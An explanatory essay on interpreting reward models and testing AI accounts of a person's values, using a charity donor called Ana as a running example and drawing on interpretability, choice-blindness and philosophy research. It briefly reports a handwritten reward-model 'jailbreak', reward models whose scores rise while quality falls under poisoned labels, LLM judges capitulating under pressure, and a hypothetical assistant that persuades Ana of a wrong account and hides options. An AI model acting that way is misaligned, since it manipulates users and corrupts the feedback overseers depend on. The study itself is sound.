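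Their other finding is more useful for catching unexpected cases. They located typical examples of each quality in the model's internal numbers, then measured how far new answers were from those examples. Some answers were far from all six qualities, so the model may have scored them for reasons nobody had named. When the researchers left such answers out while training an assistant, it won 62.5% of comparisons against the untrained version, compared with 57.3% when they kept every answer and 54.3% when they left out the same number at random. These win rates come from a single run. If they hold up, Ana's assistant could use the same measurement to recognize when a charity is unlike anything it can describe, and ask her about it.

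### Do the labels mean what they say?

Probes find only the qualities that researchers choose to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit. This small network rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of features from a much larger set, nearly all of which are zero for any one text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM that calculates its score directly from such features:

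score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here zᵢ is how active feature i is, and wᵢ is its weight. This didn't make the model less accurate. The best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Reading it is still a lot of work, because it has about 65,000 features and up to 192 can contribute to one score.

GPT-4o labeled each feature after reading texts that activated it. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations". But one of the paper's three example texts for it is a stock closing line inviting further questions, so the feature may respond to something more like courteous customer service. Another feature, labeled "Derogatory and offensive", was active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. Both labels are plausible but could be wrong. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a similar reward model for truthfulness, in which only four of the ten most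 prominent features had labels directly related to judging whether a statement is correct. One of the ten was labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements".

Researchers therefore need to test a feature's label by changing the feature's effect on the scores. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe answers to risky questions rose, and other scores hardly changed. This shows that the feature is active mainly on such answers, including in data the researchers hadn't used to choose it. But the feature may not mean "safe", because the scoring formula guarantees that scores will shift wherever the feature is active. A feature that responded to apologies might have passed the same test, since safe answers to risky questions often begin with an apology.

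A stricter test changes the text so that the label and a rival explanation predict different results. Say an inspector finds a feature in Ana's reward model with the label "helps local people", but suspects that it only responds to the name of her street:

| Change to the letter | If the feature means "helps local people" | If it means "names Ana's street" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the street name from the food bank's letter | Little change | Feature and score fall |
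| Mention that a clinic abroad has an office on her street | Little change | Feature and score rise |

In most reward models, the inspector also has to change the feature directly without changing the text, because later layers might ignore the feature. If the feature responds to what the label describes, and the score responds to the feature, the label deserves some trust. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports finding features that raised or lowered the score of a preference model with seven billion parameters, and using them to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand.

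Another approach fixes the labels in advance. In a concept bottleneck, the model scores an answer on a list of named concepts, then calculates the reward from those scores alone. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) used ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and readability, with weights that depend on the prompt. Their method for choosing which concept labels to collect improved accuracy on the concepts faster than random choice, without making the model worse at predicting preferences.

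Readers can see how much "honesty" contributed to a score, but not how the neural network produced the honesty score itself. GPT-4o supplied the labels here too, so high accuracy means agreement with GPT-4o about honesty. As with any fixed set of features, the model must also ignore anything not on the list or count it under another name. A bottleneck model for Ana might count her neighbours' attention as part of "local".

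### Describing the choices in words

A reward model learns from people's choices, so researchers can also look for patterns in the choices themselves. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model read pairs of answers and suggest principles, such as "select the more polite output", that would explain people's preferences. Their program merged similar principles, tested how well each one reproduced the recorded choices, and kept the best. A language model then used this short list to predict choices.

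To check the method, they first tested whether it could recover known preferences, using 30 made-up choices that followed three rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The resulting principles often came close to these rules. In a harder test with real data, they reversed people's choices, so that the answer people had rejected always won. With principles drawn from 65 of these reversed choices, GPT-4o correctly predicted 66% of a separate set, compared with 27% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a correct list can still fail if the model using it can't apply it.

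Findeis and colleagues say that such a list loses information and that other lists might fit equally well, just as Ana's two possible motives do.

Movva and colleagues distinguish between the measurable preferences in a set of choices, which are the ways the options differ, and the expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict what people choose. An inspector who saw only the appeals Ana received, and not which ones she answered, could therefore discover that her choices can't separate her two motives.

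Movva and colleagues apply a sparse autoencoder to the differences between paired answers, usually with 32 features per dataset and about four active for each pair. GPT-5 writes a label for each feature. A second model then uses the label to judge which answer in each new pair has more of the feature, and the researchers keep the label if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual activity. This check is useful but lenient. With 300 examples and 32 features, a label could pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. The researchers treat labels as a starting point and recommend reading examples as well.

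Two other checks are more convincing. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. The second check used data from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. One feature suggested that users strongly disliked refusals, often when the other answer was unsafe. If that reading was right, reversing the votes on the clearest examples should make a reward model safer. Reversing up to 1,000 votes raised the model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same.

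Across the seven datasets, the readable features achieved on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. That is a lot for four features per pair, but it leaves about a third of the improvement without a description. The missing third might be harmless detail, or it might include something like the robot arm's small weight on speed.

### Criteria that people write themselves

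Researchers can build a reward model that people can read from the start, instead of explaining a finished one. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *CoVal*, with about 1,000 participants from 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 invented requests to a chatbot on topics where people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. They ranked four answers to each request, then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write their own criteria, which only they rated.

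After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The full version keeps all of them, including those that conflict. The core version has at most four compatible criteria per request, chosen with help from a language model and human reviewers. For the economics question, the core criteria include citing evidence from basic income trials and not implying that poorer people are lazy.

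In the core version, an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. In the full version, each criterion it meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. So does one that a single participant wrote and rated 10, which seems generous to that participant.

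For the test, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the first study and 297 new. They used 140 of the requests and showed three answers to each: the one the crowd had liked best, a rewrite meant to satisfy more of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scored one a little over 60% of the time. This was true of both new and returning participants, so the criteria also worked for people who hadn't written them. Larger differences in score predicted people's choices better.

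Agreement with the crowd's overall order was higher. The scores put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order as the crowd did (0.75 for the full version and 0.76 for the core). Agreement with a crowd can be higher than agreement with its members. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a score that favours A matches the crowd's order but agrees with only 60% of its members. The 0.75 may be the relevant figure for a company deciding how its chatbot should answer everybody, but the relevant figure for Ana is 60%, where chance is 50%.

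On the original answers, agreement with the crowd was 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the core, even though those answers had prompted the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the original answers had a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have made people's choices easier to predict, so the lower figures are puzzling. One possible explanation is that the new answers suited the criteria unusually well because they included a rewrite built around those criteria.

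CoVal's main advantage is that people can dispute its criteria. In one request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 met all four core criteria in its thinking mode and two in its chat mode. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't tell parents to express unconditional love can delete that criterion and recalculate the scores, and thinking mode still wins by three to two. Nobody can do that with an ordinary reward model. But the ready-made criteria may have influenced what participants wrote, and an assistant trained to score highly might learn to meet each criterion only superficially.

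### When there is no reward model to open

Ana's assistant may have no separate reward model of her. Its developer probably used a reward model in training, but that model would reflect many annotators' preferences, and the assistant doesn't need it after training. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* addresses part of this problem by training probes on a chat model's internal activity to estimate what feedback the model learned to expect, then comparing those estimates with the real feedback. The comparison may show whether the model learned what its annotators rewarded, but Ana wasn't one of the annotators, so it doesn't show whether the model learned her values.

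Some systems do build a separate component for each user, often a short list of numbers learned from that user's choices. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) notes that such components improve predictions but leave open what they represent. An inspector could edit Ana's numbers and see which recommendations change, much as Holmov and colleagues did with the representation of the user inside small language models. Companies that sell AI assistants rarely give customers the access this requires. Without it, Ana can still change one detail at a time in a list of charities and see which charity the assistant recommends, but she again faces the original difficulty of knowing which details to change.

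### From what the model rewards to what Ana values

Even a label that passes every intervention describes only the model. In one of Movva and colleagues' datasets, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The annotators seem to have disliked these answers because they were irrelevant, not because they mentioned the environment. When the researchers read the examples, sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that emphasises sustainability, even where the annotators would want to hear about it.

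The same caution applies if an inspector finds a large weight on "local" in a model of Ana. The weight means that the assistant will favour local causes when the food bank closes, not that Ana would. But the inspector now knows to ask her to choose between a local fund that sends no reports and a clinic that does.

Inspection is most useful when it finds a factor nobody had thought to ask about. The reward model might give the most weight to whether a transfer is free, because Ana's bank charges for sending money abroad and she has never paid that fee. Questions about loyalty or results would not have revealed this, and she can probably say at once whether the fee put her off. If it did, the assistant should offer her the clinic again with the fee already covered.

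## What does it show when a person agrees with the AI's account?

Suppose Ana's assistant tells her, "You give to the food bank because you are loyal to your community", and she agrees. How strongly her agreement supports this account depends on how often she would also have agreed with a wrong one.

### What a yes is worth

Take some invented figures. People accept 95% of accounts that are right, and 75% of accounts that are wrong but fluent. The likelihood ratio of a yes is then

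0.95 / 0.75 ≈ 1.27

If the loyalty account had a 50% probability of being right before Ana answered, her yes raises that to 1.27 / 2.27, or about 56%. If loyalty was instead one of three equally likely explanations of her giving, her yes raises its probability from 33% to only 39%. A no would change the probability far more, because its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, which would lower a 50% probability to about 17%.

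Nearly everything depends on how often people accept wrong accounts:

| Share of wrong accounts people accept | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Probability that the account is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 75% | 1.27 | 56% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

Studies of AI accounts often don't measure how readily people accept conclusions drawn about someone else. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw conclusions about 18 people from their ChatGPT histories. The participants rated 77% of 215 conclusions as accurate, but they had picked about half of these themselves because they stood out. Nobody asked them whether conclusions about a stranger also fit them. If they would have rated 70% of those as accurate too, the 77% would be very weak evidence that the model knew them in particular.

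### Accounts that are true of everybody

Psychologists have studied this kind of agreement since the 1940s. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. Without knowing this, 34 of the 39 students gave their sketch a 4 or 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well it revealed their basic characteristics.

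One statement said that the students tended to be critical of themselves, and 38 of them accepted it, probably because it was true of them. Forer compares such statements to saying that an animal with a backbone has two eyes. The students' mistake was to conclude that the questionnaire was good at revealing personality. All but one gave it a 4 or 5 for this, and these ratings had no clear relation to how many statements the student had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Ana could make the same mistake if she recognised herself in a few pleasant sentences and then trusted the assistant with her money.

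*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed the dozens of experiments that followed. People accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. They also tend to rate a description as more accurate when told it was written for them than when told it is true of people in general. An assistant's account of Ana is likely to be flattering, and it really was written for her.

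People's answers also depend on what they are asked. In one experiment, students thought a generic sketch was accurate, but when asked directly, they didn't think it described them as unique individuals. In another, people rated a generic sketch as more accurate than their real test results, but less specific to them. An AI that people rate only for accuracy can therefore score better by being vague. It would help to ask Ana whether the account would fit her sister just as well. Forer thought that people judge a description more reliably one statement at a time than as a whole.

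### Picking out one's own report

A person who agrees with a vague account is at least agreeing with something true. Accepting a specific account that is false would be a more serious mistake, but the evidence suggests people are less prone to it.

In *Science versus the stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) gave 52 students two personality profiles, one from a standard test they had taken and one bogus. Students picked the real one more often than chance, 79% of the time according to Vyse's *Why Are Millennials Turning to Astrology?*. The same students couldn't pick out their own astrological description, so the method doesn't make every account look accurate.

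Hunt and Biggs (2011), in *Gullibility and psychometrics*, tested 26 employees on 16 traits. Some received correct descriptions. The rest received reversed descriptions, so someone with a high score read the description for a low one. Ratings of the correct and reversed descriptions differed significantly on 15 of the 16 traits. But Hunt and Biggs don't report the average ratings, so we can't tell how many of the reversed descriptions people accepted.

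Other results are weaker. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which final-year and graduate students could tell their real profile from its exact opposite, but second-year students could not. A second group of second-years could, so the effect may be small among students at that stage. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), only 14 of 23 participants picked their true profile over its opposite, which could easily be luck.

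Suppose Ana is as good at telling a right account from a bogus one as the students in the 2008 experiment. If the assistant's account is right, she picks it over a bogus one 79% of the time. If it is no better than the bogus one, she picks it 50% of the time. Her picking it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.79 / 0.5 = 1.58, which raises the probability that the account is right from 50% to 61%. A plain yes raises it to only 56%. If she picked the assistant's account in three such tests on separate statements, the probability would rise to about 80%.

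But the people in these experiments had an easy task, because they compared their own profile with its opposite or with one unrelated to them. Ana has to tell whether her donations come from loyalty or from a liking for visible results, when either would explain all of them. The experiments don't show that people can make that kind of distinction.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

People may also accept a false account of something they did a moment ago. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and that many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness. When they later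 reversed people's answers to questions about moral and political issues, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

Wu tried the same thing with the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. After some choices, they saw the answer they had selected on a new page and were asked why they preferred it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

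The 91% makes people look more suggestible than they probably were. Only 42 of the 200 explanations, or 21%, clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 drew on the answer the participant had chosen, so these people remembered something about it even though they didn't object. A further 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have noticed without saying so.

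The participants also had little reason to care about these answers, and they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Ana would notice if her assistant said she had been giving to a clinic abroad, but she might not notice a mistake about her reasons for giving, because she may have thought about them as little as the participants had thought about Lucifer.

Having an AI judge the accounts may not avoid the problem, because some models also accept false claims about their own choices. Wu tested fifteen language models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each picked an answer and explained why, and was then calmly told that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some apparently caught the false claim only because their earlier reasons were still in the conversation.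 When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its choice without reasons, it accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also got significantly worse, but six still caught nearly every false claim.

Pressure worked much better than trickery. Wu told the models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Of the thirteen models with usable results, the median one changed its answer 91% of the time. AI judges like these would be a poor check on an account if its author were also arguing for it.

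Wu's last experiment tested how wrong choices in the training data affect a reward model. It swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 comparisons. With 30% swapped, the smaller of two reward models still ranked more than 61% of held-out pairs correctly, only 4.5 percentage points fewer than with clean data. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the comparisons were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

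The order of the scores determines which answer wins, so a smaller gap isn't a fault in itself. A more worrying result is that with 10% of labels swapped, the model reversed its preference on 11% of pairs, while its accuracy fell by less than one point. Retraining on the same data might also have reversed some of these preferences. Swapping labels on the pairs that were hardest to tell apart did much more damage than swapping them on easy pairs. With half the labels swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The model's own scores still rose as the number of answers increased, so anyone watching those scores would have thought the system was improving.

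The two experiments together suggest that people can endorse a preference they never had, and that if such endorsements get into the training data, the usual accuracy figure may hardly change. The 91% isn't an estimate of how many training labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps people's answers, and annotators record their choice before anyone asks for a reason.

### A month of chatting, then an explanation

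The study by Yun and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and Stanford, comes closer to Ana's situation because its participants judged accounts of their own values. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, chatted with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day had instructions to act like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages over about 24 days. They also filled in the 57-item values questionnaire, rating each item from 1 to 6. In a two-hour session, they examined what the AI had inferred about them.

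The 13 participants who were convinced by the end that AI can understand human values had formed a belief about AI in general. Yun and colleagues say they measured how people perceived the AI, not whether it was right. When the AI filled in the questionnaire for a participant, it matched their rating exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guessing would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point a third to half of the time, depending on the person's answers. The AI had clearly learned something, but a fairer comparison would have been with a model that knew only a participant's age and occupation, and the study doesn't report a score for one.

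Part of the study tested participants' agreement by including wrong accounts. The AI answered five questions on each participant's behalf, in four unlabeled versions. One version was based on the participant's chats, another on their questionnaire scores, a third on random values, and the fourth on what the AI thought was the opposite view. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6.

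| What the AI's answer used | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Three questions the participant wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Their questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of their views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

On average, participants could tell the right accounts from the wrong ones. A single rating is less reliable. Answers based on random values scored around the middle of the scale, and one participant rated both his own version and its opposite 6 because he found no contradiction between them. Style also affected the ratings, because the versions based on chats copied participants' writing style, and a person can recognise their own phrasing in an opinion they don't hold.

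Participants then compared the charts blind, and three quarters preferred the one from their own questionnaire. They read the AI's reasons for each rating only after this comparison, and some began to change their minds.

One man rated national security 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never talked about it. Writing on his behalf, the AI explained that it was "not really something I think about". After reading this, he said: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But many people value national security and rarely think about it, especially if they have always lived somewhere safe. Yun and colleagues see his agreement as automation bias, meaning that he trusted the machine over his own judgment.

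### Correction or persuasion?

Some of these changes of mind may mean that the AI caught a real mistake, since people fill in questionnaires carelessly. One participant admitted that she had misread some questions about leadership, which the AI had understood correctly. Another said that Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that she might give stronger answers next time, as the AI had done. A third gave caring for nature a 5 where the AI gave it a 2, but she thought the difference was fair because she did little to protect nature. Even the man who gave way on national security may have learned something true about his motives. He said that he had been telling himself a story about why he was doing a PhD, and that his wish to be rich had leaked into his chats.

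Correction and persuasion look the same because in both cases the person disagrees with the AI, reads its reason and then agrees. One way to tell them apart is to look at what changed the person's mind. The woman who misread the questions could point to the words she had got wrong, but the man who changed his mind about national security had only the AI's reason, which was based on something he hadn't said. Another participant laughed when the AI used his cheap lunch, a kebab, as evidence that he didn't care about wealth, and that reason was easy to dismiss because he could see what evidence it was based on.

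A better test would include a control. On some questions where the AI disagreed with participants, they would see its real rating and reason. On others, where it agreed with them, they would see an invented rating three points away with an equally fluent reason. If people deferred to the AI on 40% of the real disagreements and 35% of the invented ones, nearly all of the effect would be persuasion. If the second figure were 5%, the AI would mostly be reminding them of something true. Yun and colleagues didn't run this test, so we can't tell from their study how much of the effect was persuasion.

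Psychoanalysts and their critics had a similar dispute. Critics complained that analysts counted a patient's acceptance of an interpretation as confirmation but dismissed a rejection as resistance. In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Sigmund Freud replied that he gave little weight to a plain yes or a plain no. He looked for indirect confirmation, such as new memories that fitted the interpretation and added to it. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that an analyst's suggestions could produce these memories too, so what patients say in treatment can't confirm the interpretation by itself.

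If the loyalty account reminds Ana of the time she turned down a job in another city, that memory is better evidence than her simply agreeing. But she went looking for it after hearing that she was loyal, and she may have had other reasons to stay. An email from that week telling a friend why she was turning the job down would be much better evidence, because the assistant's account couldn't have influenced it.

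### When a wrong account comes true

Once a person accepts a wrong account, it can affect what they do next. Suppose Ana gives to charity because she cares about visible results, but the assistant persuades her that she gives out of loyalty to her community. A month later, a friend asks her to support a clinic abroad that sends donors photographs and figures. She would once have liked the idea, but she now thinks of herself as someone who gives locally, so she says no. The assistant had predicted this, so its record improves. It may also stop showing her appeals from abroad, which would leave her no chance to prove it wrong.

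There is evidence for some of these steps. Wu cites follow-up experiments in which people who had received the wrong face preferred it in later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance and liking for change. Those who read the "high" version later rated themselves higher on these traits in a personality questionnaire, but it isn't clear that they also behaved differently. These studies also don't show how long such effects last, and an assistant that repeats its account every week might have a stronger effect than a single profile. Wu also cites work showing that language models can be very persuasive about politics, so they can probably influence what people believe about themselves too.

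This spoils the held-out prediction test if Ana has seen the account before she makes the choices. The simplest remedy is to test on choices she made earlier. A company with many users could also measure the effect by writing twelve statements about each user, showing the user six at random, keeping the other six sealed, and comparing how well each set predicts what the user does over the next year. If 85% of the predictions from the shown statements came true, and 70% of those from the sealed statements, the 15-point difference would be the effect of telling people, and 70% would be the fair measure of what the AI had known.

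Experience alone may not teach Ana to be more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students talked to AI assistants, some of which had given more helpful advice than others in the past. When nobody told the students whether the advice had been right, the assistants' record had no detectable effect on how persuasive they were at the end. Students who got feedback after each conversation did adjust how much they relied on the advice. Nobody can give Ana that feedback on the account of her values, because nobody has the correct answer.

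### Making agreement harder to win

A tester can make Ana's agreement more informative by changing what she sees and when she sees it. First, before she reads the assistant's account, the tester can ask her to write down why she gives to the food bank and to describe one occasion when she nearly gave to something else. If she mentions the clinic and what stopped her, the assistant has evidence that its wording couldn't have shaped. Yun and colleagues propose that chatbots ask people what they think first, but they didn't test the idea. One weakness of this method is that people can't always put their values into words, so an account shouldn't count as wrong just because it says something Ana left out.

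She should then see the account next to decoy accounts, which are wrong on purpose but just as fluent. Their quality determines how much the test is worth. Yun and colleagues' participants often spotted the opposite version at once, so beating a decoy like that proves little. Ana's decoys should explain the same donations, be about as long and as flattering, and come from the same language model:

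| | Account |
|---|---|
| A | You stand by the people around you, and you give where you belong. |
| B | You want your help to matter, and you give where you can see that it does. |
| C | You like doing good alongside others, and you give where your neighbours give too. |

Of the three accounts, A is the assistant's real one. Suppose one of the three is right, each is equally likely to be, and people in Ana's position pick the right one 60% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If Ana picks A, the probability that it is right rises from 33% to 60%, compared with 39% after a plain yes. The tester would need to measure the 60% on people whose motives are known from other evidence, and such evidence is hard to get. The tester doesn't have to deceive Ana, because she can know that two of the accounts are decoys as long as she doesn't know which.

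The comparison also has to be blind. If she knows which account is the assistant's, she may choose it because the assistant has been useful, or reject it because she dislikes being analysed. Removing the label isn't enough if one account copies her phrasing and the others don't. It also helps to include a generic account, because if she likes it as much as the others, her approval doesn't show that the AI knows anything about her. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) used this kind of comparison for AI-written replies, having 20 people rank one based on an AI's profile of them, one based on their own questionnaire and one generic reply.

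Explanations should come last. Ana records her choice, then reads the assistant's reasons and the evidence behind them, and can choose again. The reasons may help her spot a mistake like the cheap kebab or remember something she had forgotten. But the tester should keep both answers and treat only the first as her independent judgment. Yun and colleagues followed this order with their charts, so they could see people change their minds. They also suggest that an explanation should give reasons for and against its conclusion and show how uncertain it is, though they haven't tested whether this makes people less likely to defer to it.

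Ana may well say that all three accounts describe her, and she might be right, since people can have several motives for the same donation. But if she agrees with all three, her agreement gives the assistant no reason to prefer its own. A better test would be for the assistant to ask her to choose between the local fund that sends no reports and the clinic that does, before telling her which one it predicts she will pick.

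## What would the person endorse on reflection, and can that be tested?

Suppose Ana says she would rather support a local fund than a clinic abroad, and her assistant replies, "You would choose the clinic if you thought about it." Nothing she says now can refute this, because the claim is about her counterfactual endorsement, meaning what she would approve of under other conditions. Some philosophers think counterfactual endorsement is the right standard for what is good for a person. Their arguments help show which versions of the assistant's claim make sense, and which of those anyone could check.

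### What a better-informed Ana would want

People sometimes want things because they are mistaken about them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want things they would enjoy, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tried it.

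*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) uses this idea to define what is good for a person, A. A+ is A with full information about himself and his circumstances, and with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. What is good for A is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's position.

A+ gives advice for A and doesn't just report his own wishes. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed the account this way to avoid the known error of assuming that a person and their improved version need the same things. For example, Ana+ already knows everything about every charity, so she has no use for an auditor's report, but she might still want Ana to read one.

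In *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), Lewis (1999) says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis's conditions are less demanding than Railton's. According to Sobel, they require a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact, so Ana would have to picture vividly what the clinic does but wouldn't have to learn its accounts.

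The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on a standard of this kind. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It relies on the wishes that converge under this extrapolation. In a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that Railton was defining what is good for a person, so his account has to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky, they say, wanted a method a machine could use to find out what people value, and such a method only needs to be accurate enough.

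Applied to Ana's assistant, the argument goes like this:

1. People sometimes want something because they are mistaken about it.
2. Getting it may then not be good for them.
3. What is good for a person must still connect with what she cares about.
4. Correcting her mistakes preserves that connection, because the corrected desires are still hers.
5. So what is good for her is what she would want for herself if her mistakes were corrected.
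6. The AI can predict what that would be.

Philosophers disagree mostly about the fourth and fifth steps. The sixth is an empirical claim that Railton didn't need but Ana's assistant does.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to correct the desires first. We put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and changing the batteries would be pointless.

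Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing. In a careful ice-cream tasting, people might cleanse their palates and try the flavours in different orders. This gives them a more accurate impression of each flavour without anyone deciding in advance which one they should prefer.

I think a tester can also use Sobel's reply to decide which corrections to make. Showing Ana what the clinic does makes her picture of it more accurate. Making her more generous might also change her choice, but it wouldn't correct any mistake about the clinic, so her choice would then be weaker evidence of what she already values.

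### Lives that nobody can compare

Sobel was also one of the main critics of these theories. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that they are unworkable, partly because no single person could know what all of her possible lives would be like.

Some experiences can only be understood by having them, and having one can rule out another. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had several kisses can't learn what another would have been like as a first kiss. Ana would have the same problem if she tried to compare thirty years as a nurse abroad with thirty years on her street. If she lived the nurse's life first, she would then experience life on her street as a former nurse, which isn't the life she was supposed to be judging.

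One could imagine making Ana forget each life before she starts the next, then giving her back all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from outside may be very different from living it, and the Ana who remembers both would judge them with values that neither life gave her. Sobel also suspects the process might drive her mad.

The best reply to Sobel's argument is to ask for less precision. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of the argument by the essayist Gwern, points out that it requires the ideal judge never to make a mistake. Few methods of judging anything could meet that requirement. If we drop it, Ana could compare lives in pairs, as people do when they choose a career, and accept that some comparisons have no clear winner. Despite these difficulties, Sobel's later paper calls informed-desire accounts the most plausible available.

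This reply works better for choices like Ana's than for choices between whole lives. She doesn't need thirty years as a nurse to learn what fifty euros pays for at a clinic. But if her assistant says that she would be happier abroad, Sobel's objection applies almost fully.

### Why should Ana listen to her?

Even if we could find out what Ana+ wants, Ana might not care. Connie Rosati makes this objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin's (1995) review of that paper illustrates the objection with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to her friends. If she has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate.

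Rosati adds that the adviser may not be a coherent person. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of cheerful insensitivity, the adviser would have to take on such different personalities that they would have no stable one from which to prefer either life.

Norlin replies that both objections depend on the adviser knowing everything. They have much less force against an adviser who knows only what the person herself could learn. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people are motivated partly by ideals about who they want to be. If Ana already wants to be less partial to her own street, she has some reason to follow the advice of a less partial version of herself.

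Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's account either lacks authority over the actual person or is circular.

Norlin's reply implies that an assistant should give the imagined Ana's view more weight the closer she is to the real one. An Ana who has read two reports and slept on them is easy to take seriously. By contrast, Sobel worried that an adviser accustomed to perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after severe brain damage.

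### More than one improved Ana

We have assumed so far that there is one answer to what Ana would want on reflection. Carlsmith (2021) doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values*.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. Should an altruist's idealised self have read it? She would now call its effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had shown her a better way to live. "Full information" seems to include the novel, which makes the question more urgent. The order of events might matter too, since people's values often depend on which friend they met or which book they read first.

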